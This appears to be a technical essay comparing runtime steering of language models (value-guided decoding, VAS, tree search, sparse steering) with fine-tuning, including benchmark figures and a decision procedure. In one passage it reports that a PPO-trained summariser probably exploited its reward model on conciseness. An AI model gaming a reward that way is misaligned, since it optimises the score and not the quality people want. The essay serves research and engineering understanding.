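The simplest way to train the value model is to have the frozen model write many answers, score them, and train the value model to predict the final score from every partial answer. Mudgal and colleagues also propose CD-Q, which uses the fact that the value of a partial answer equals the average value after the next token, weighted by the frozen model's probabilities. CD-Q can therefore learn from answers that another model wrote.

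A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, too many to score at every step. In *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) score only the most probable tokens, for example the top 20, and give the rest the average of those tokens' values. Their method is usually called VAS.

Mudgal and colleagues also steer in blocks. The frozen model writes several continuations of, say, 32 tokens, the system keeps the one with the highest value, and the process repeats. This resembles best-of-n sampling, except that the system selects several times within an answer instead of once at the end.

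### Where the equivalence fails

If the value model overestimates an option by e, steering multiplies its odds by an extra exp(e/β). With β = 0.1, overestimating a bad token by 0.2 makes its odds 7.4 times what they should be. Such errors are common because it is hard to predict from a few words how good the whole answer will be. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes value estimates for partial text as often wrong, and *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) attributes some of PPO's instability on long sequences to such errors. GRPO avoids the problem during training by using the rewards of finished attempts, which aren't available to a system that steers token by token.

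Even on complete answers, Mudgal and colleagues' value models agreed with human preferences only 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model whose scores they were trained on. Better estimates improve the steered answers. When Han, Shenfeld and colleagues increased the training data from 32,000 to 96,000 examples, the value model's squared error fell from 0.85 to 0.68 and the average reward of the steered answers rose from 0.29 to 0.41.

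A value function trained on the frozen model's answers can give the wrong values for a steered model. Suppose the frozen model is equally likely to start an answer with opening A or opening B. A always leads to a reward of 0.5, while B leads to a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. If the frozen model writes the rest, both openings earn 0.5 on average, so the value function gives them the same value. But a steered model can avoid the bad continuations after B. With β = 0.1, the best policy for the whole answer chooses B about 74 times as often as A.

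The correct value for steering a whole answer is β · log( average of exp(reward/β) ), where the average covers the frozen model's possible continuations. For B this is 0.93. *Q♯* (2025) criticises Controlled Decoding and VAS for using the ordinary average and shows that guidance with the corrected value converges to the best policy under the KL penalty. It reports higher accuracy at a lower KL divergence than either method.

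**Options with little or no probability.** The formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so it can't raise a probability of zero, and it may not raise a very small one enough. Suppose an ideal answer has a probability of one in a million and a reward of 1, and all other answers have a reward of 0. With β = 0.1, the formula raises the ideal answer's probability to only about 2%, and a system that scores just the top 20 tokens may never reach it. Reinforcement learning with the same reference model and penalty has the same target, so it doesn't remove this limit. With training, however, a developer can first fine-tune the reference model on demonstrations.

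Steering with a fixed value function becomes less reliable as tasks get longer. If an agent makes 50 choices and the value function has a 2% chance of a ruinous mistake at each, the agent avoids them all only 36% of the time. Training on final outcomes makes sequences with these mistakes less likely, while a fixed value function repeats them. Steering is also harder in physical environments, because a robot has to predict the result of an action before scoring it, whereas the text after each token is known exactly.

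The value in the formula should measure how good the outcome is, but SayCan's affordance only measures how likely the robot is to complete a skill. The language score therefore has to supply all the information about what the user wants, which limits how much weight a developer can give the affordance. Suppose a useful skill has a language score of 0.3 and a 50% chance of success, while an irrelevant one has a score of 0.01 and always succeeds. With β = 1, the useful skill wins by 0.15 to 0.01. With β = 0.2, which gives the affordance more weight, the irrelevant skill narrowly wins.

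### Direct comparisons with trained models

Mudgal and colleagues compared steering at runtime with three training methods (PPO, DPO and a DPO variant called IPO), all starting from the same small PaLM 2 model. For DPO and IPO, the model being trained wrote fresh pairs of answers, and the researchers used the reward to pick the better answer in each pair. They plotted each method's gain in reward against its KL divergence from the original model.

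The first test used the length of the answer as the reward, so errors in a reward model could not affect the results. Blockwise steering did better than all the trained models. With 6 candidates per block, it matched best-of-n with 50 complete answers.

The next test used a reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness, with a larger PaLM 2 model as the judge. Steering single tokens helped little, while steering in blocks clearly beat PPO and IPO but fell short of best-of-n. These results don't fit the theory well, since token-level steering follows the formula but blockwise steering and best-of-n do not. Comparing whole blocks probably works better because it requires fewer estimates from an unreliable value model, and each estimate covers more text.

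Comparing methods at the same KL divergence ignores how much compute they use at runtime. A trained model writes one answer, while blockwise steering with 8 candidates generates about eight times as much text. Mudgal and colleagues therefore also sampled several answers from a DPO model and kept the best. With equal numbers of candidates, blockwise steering was still better at producing long answers. For helpfulness and harmlessness, they applied blockwise selection and best-of-n to the DPO model, with 4 candidates each, and the two performed equally well.

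Han, Shenfeld and colleagues ran similar tests with 7-billion-parameter Llama models. GPT-4 compared summaries on accuracy to the source, coverage of the main ideas, and conciseness. On average, it chose VAS over the supervised model 75.0% of the time and over PPO 60.1% of the time. VAS nearly tied with best-of-128, winning 49.1% of the time, and used at most a sixth of the computation. In dialogue, GPT-4 chose VAS over DPO 55% of the time.

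VAS also used more computation than the trained models it beat. If the value model is as large as the language model and scores 20 candidates per token, each token takes about 21 times as much computation as with a trained model. With a value model of 1 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the factor is about 4. In the one comparison that used equal computation, Han, Shenfeld and colleagues added a tree search to the PPO model, and VAS still won 57.0% of the time.

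It is unclear how strong the PPO models were. For dialogue, PPO remained unstable even after the researchers tried three software packages and more than 20 settings. On conciseness, PPO got a higher reward than VAS, but GPT-4 preferred VAS's summaries, so PPO had probably exploited the reward model.

VAS can also steer a model whose weights are private. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter value model on 8,000 queries and GPT-3.5's responses to them, labelled as successes or failures at using a home-search tool. As GPT-3.5 wrote, they requested its five most probable next tokens and chose the one with the best combined score. Steering raised the success rate from 62.8% to 84.5% with one worked example in the prompt, and from 17.4% to 27.9% without it. Adding the example therefore helped far more than steering did. They did not compare steering with fine-tuning GPT-3.5.

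### Search with PPO's own value function

PPO trains a value function alongside the policy, and developers usually discard it after training. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) kept it and used it for Monte Carlo tree search. Before writing each token, their system explores possible continuations up to 50 times. It searches more often along branches with a high probability under the policy or a high estimated value, but also tries some less-explored ones. It then chooses the next token based on how often the search visited each candidate.

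| Test | PPO alone | PPO with best-of-n | PPO with tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive continuation of a negative text | 52.4% | 51.5% | 86.7% |
| Negative continuation of a positive text | 65.3% | 65.6% | 91.1% |
| Average worst-case toxicity (lower is better) | 0.188 | 0.178 | 0.124 |
| Question answering with generated background knowledge | 58.7% | not reported | 59.1% |
| Chatbot's average reward | 1.718 | not reported | 1.753 |

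The gains were large when the goal was a simple property of the text, such as sentiment, and small for the chatbot and question answering. The best-of-n comparison was weaker than it could have been because it used the value function to choose among the finished answers. Generating 50 candidates this way brought almost no improvement, but a reward model might have chosen better.

Even with four times as many PPO steps, the policy satisfied the sentiment goal less often than the original policy did with search, and its positive continuations were much less fluent. The search was also essential. Using the same value function to reweight single tokens instead lowered the chatbot's reward from 1.72 to 0.89, well below PPO without any steering.

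Liu, Cohen and colleagues' simple estimate is that 50 explorations per token make generation 100 times slower, though the system can reuse part of each search for the next token. That slowdown is hard to justify for a gain of about 0.04 in a chatbot's reward.

### Better values and fewer interventions

Newer methods address the two main weaknesses of guided decoding, inaccurate value estimates and heavy computation at runtime. In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) address estimates that are inaccurate because they were learned for the wrong policy. They train a value function on four answers per prompt from the frozen model, use it to steer the model towards better answers, and train it again on those answers so that it learns from the kinds of text that steering produces.

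Liu, Li and colleagues tested this on dialogue, using a 1-billion-parameter value model to steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama. GPT-4 preferred the steered answers to the original model's 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for DPO and 68.5% for VAS. The DPO-trained model beat VAS here, the reverse of the earlier result. With 300 test prompts, the 5-point lead over DPO is modest evidence that the new method is better. They estimate that their method took half as much training computation as DPO and eight times as much as VAS, but these figures leave out the extra computation that steering adds to every answer.

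The same value function can serve several models. In a test on following instructions, a value function trained with a 3-billion-parameter model raised that model's reward score from 1.6 to 13.3 and an 8-billion-parameter model's from 7.7 to 20.4. Mudgal and colleagues had also moved value functions to larger models without retraining. A developer who often replaces the language model could therefore reuse the value function instead of fine-tuning each new model.

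To reduce computation at runtime, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, steer only when the frozen model is uncertain about the next token. They assume that most tokens, such as the end of a common phrase, need no guidance. Results were usually best when the system steered between 20% and 80% of tokens, and steering all of them sometimes made answers worse.

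Hu and colleagues estimate that steering every token, with 10 candidates and a value model as large as the language model, takes about ten times the compute of ordinary generation, and that steering 20% of tokens takes about twice the compute of ordinary generation. Including the language model's own compute brings these factors closer to 11 and 3. The researchers trained each value model within a few hours on a single H200 GPU, using about 117,000 scored answers.

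One study compared steered base models with the instruction-tuned versions that Alibaba and Meta released. GPT-4o rated 100 answers per test on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Model and test | Base | Instruction-tuned | Base, all tokens steered | Base, some tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, harmful requests | 6.63 | 8.84 | 9.56 | 9.34 |
| Qwen3-4B, general instructions | 7.17 | 7.62 | 7.18 | 7.69 |
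| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful requests | 1.53 | 9.04 | 5.49 | 5.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, general instructions | 3.99 | 7.37 | 6.09 | 6.25 |

Steering brought Qwen3 up to the level of its instruction-tuned version, but Llama remained well behind its own. The Llama base model often repeated itself or copied the prompt, so the value model had few good continuations to choose from, while Qwen3's base model already wrote orderly, step-by-step answers. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, so the test doesn't cover longer answers, where post-training may matter more.

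Selective steering can also speed up best-of-n. At equal quality on an H200 GPU, the combination was 5.5 to 18.9 times faster than best-of-n alone because it needed fewer complete answers. It used about twice as much memory because the value model has to stay loaded.

### Combining the two

The methods can be combined because π* can be the starting point for another round of steering. Mudgal and colleagues applied their value function to a DPO model that had not been used to train it. With 8 candidates per block, the combination did about as well as steering the original model with 32 candidates per block. DPO had already provided half of the total KL divergence, so less had to come from steering.

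Another combination trains a model to work under a runtime rule. Grammar-constrained decoding blocks any token that would make the output invalid, such as a word where a program expects a number. This guarantees the format, but it may force the model into a partial output that it continues badly. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the weights with the constraint in place. Across three tasks and three model sizes, the trained models scored an average of 9.8 points higher than the frozen models under the same constraint, when both chose the most probable valid token at each step.

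The frozen model could recover much of the difference through beam search, which explores several outputs in parallel. On one task, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.752 to 0.857. Training can reduce the need for such a search, but one incomplete version of the training objective lowered the same model's score to 0.597.

A developer can also steer a model first, then fine-tune it on the best steered outputs. The model then learns some of what the search found, and later outputs take no more compute than usual. Liu, Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar use of tree search but expect difficulties, because building search trees is slower than ordinary sampling and visit counts may be a weak training signal when there are so many possible tokens.

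### What each approach requires

| | Training the weights | Steering at runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Demonstrations, rankings, recorded attempts, or new attempts with rewards | Scored attempts for a value function, or a program that can check candidates |
| Access to weights | Necessary, directly or through a provider's fine-tuning service | Not necessary. Token steering needs next-token probabilities, and best-of-n needs only finished outputs |
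| Training compute | Updates to the large model, plus any new attempts | Updates to a value model, which can be smaller. None if a program does the scoring |
| Cost per output | The same as for the original model | About 2 to 20 times as much for token steering, n times for best-of-n, up to 100 times for tree search |
| Response to a changed environment | New training, unless the old training covered the change | Immediate if the value function recognises the change. Otherwise it needs retraining |
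| Reversibility | The developer can restore an old checkpoint, but can't easily remove one learned habit | The developer can weaken the steering or switch it off at once |
| Typical failure | Exploiting the reward, or losing other abilities | Choosing an overestimated option, or having no good option to choose |

Whether training or steering uses less compute depends heavily on how many answers the system will produce. Suppose training takes 2,000 GPU-hours, an ordinary answer takes one GPU-second, and steering doubles that. Ignoring the compute for the value function, training uses less in total after 7.2 million answers. If steering instead multiplies the compute per answer by ten, the threshold falls to 800,000. Cursor reports 400 million requests a day for Tab, and at that rate even 7.2 million answers would take under half an hour.

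Runtime steering is easy to remove, which can also be a weakness. Anyone who runs a model without its value function gets the unsteered behaviour, so a company that publishes a model's weights can't rely on steering to keep the model safe.

### A decision procedure

1. Sample the existing model many times on typical tasks. If good outputs almost never appear, start with demonstrations, because there is nothing for steering to select.

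2. Test the score. Let it pick the best of, say, 8 outputs, and have an independent grader check whether the picks are better than average. If they aren't, fix the score before using it for either approach.

3. Find out when the score becomes reliable. If it only works on finished outputs, use best-of-n or train on final outcomes. Token steering makes sense only if a value model can judge unfinished ones.

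4. Estimate the number of outputs and the acceptable delay. High volume and impatient users favour training.

5. Separate what is stable from what changes. Put lasting skills in the weights, and keep personal preferences, temporary rules and the current state of the environment at runtime.

6. Compare the candidates at equal cost per output, including a trained model that also gets several tries.

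A chat assistant with millions of users should usually get its general helpfulness from training on rankings, because the goal is fairly stable and steering, which makes every answer several times as expensive, would soon cost more than the training. Steering suits preferences that differ between users. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues made answers steadily shorter by increasing the strength of one value function, and Mudgal and colleagues combined values for helpfulness and length without retraining. A small company that rents another company's model may see only finished answers. It can start with better prompts and best-of-n, and consider fine-tuning if its volume grows.

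Tests can check a coding agent's finished program, but few value models can predict whether a half-written one will work. The natural way to steer the agent is therefore to have it write several programs and keep one that passes. If each try at a task succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of four tries succeeds 76% of the time. A model trained to succeed 60% of the time on one try reaches 84% with two, using half the compute at runtime. A company with many users should probably train on test results and still allow a second try on hard tasks. It also needs some tests that neither the training nor the selection uses.

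Some restrictions should be enforced at runtime instead of trained into the weights, because training only makes an agent less likely to break them. A grammar can guarantee that every tool call has a valid format, and a permission system can block the deletion of files.

A household robot with a reliable set of skills can start with SayCan's approach, because the estimates of each skill's success can respond to the current state of the kitchen without retraining the planner. The developer should add a separate check for damage, because an action that is likely to succeed can still be unsafe.

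If the robot plans correctly but can't open the drawer, better steering of the plan won't help. The developer has to train the drawer skill, first on demonstrations and then on the robot's own attempts. For long tasks such as folding laundry, where no list of skills covers every movement, the results from Physical Intelligence favour training the robot model itself. A value function can still choose among the model's proposed movements if it chooses quickly enough for the robot to keep moving.
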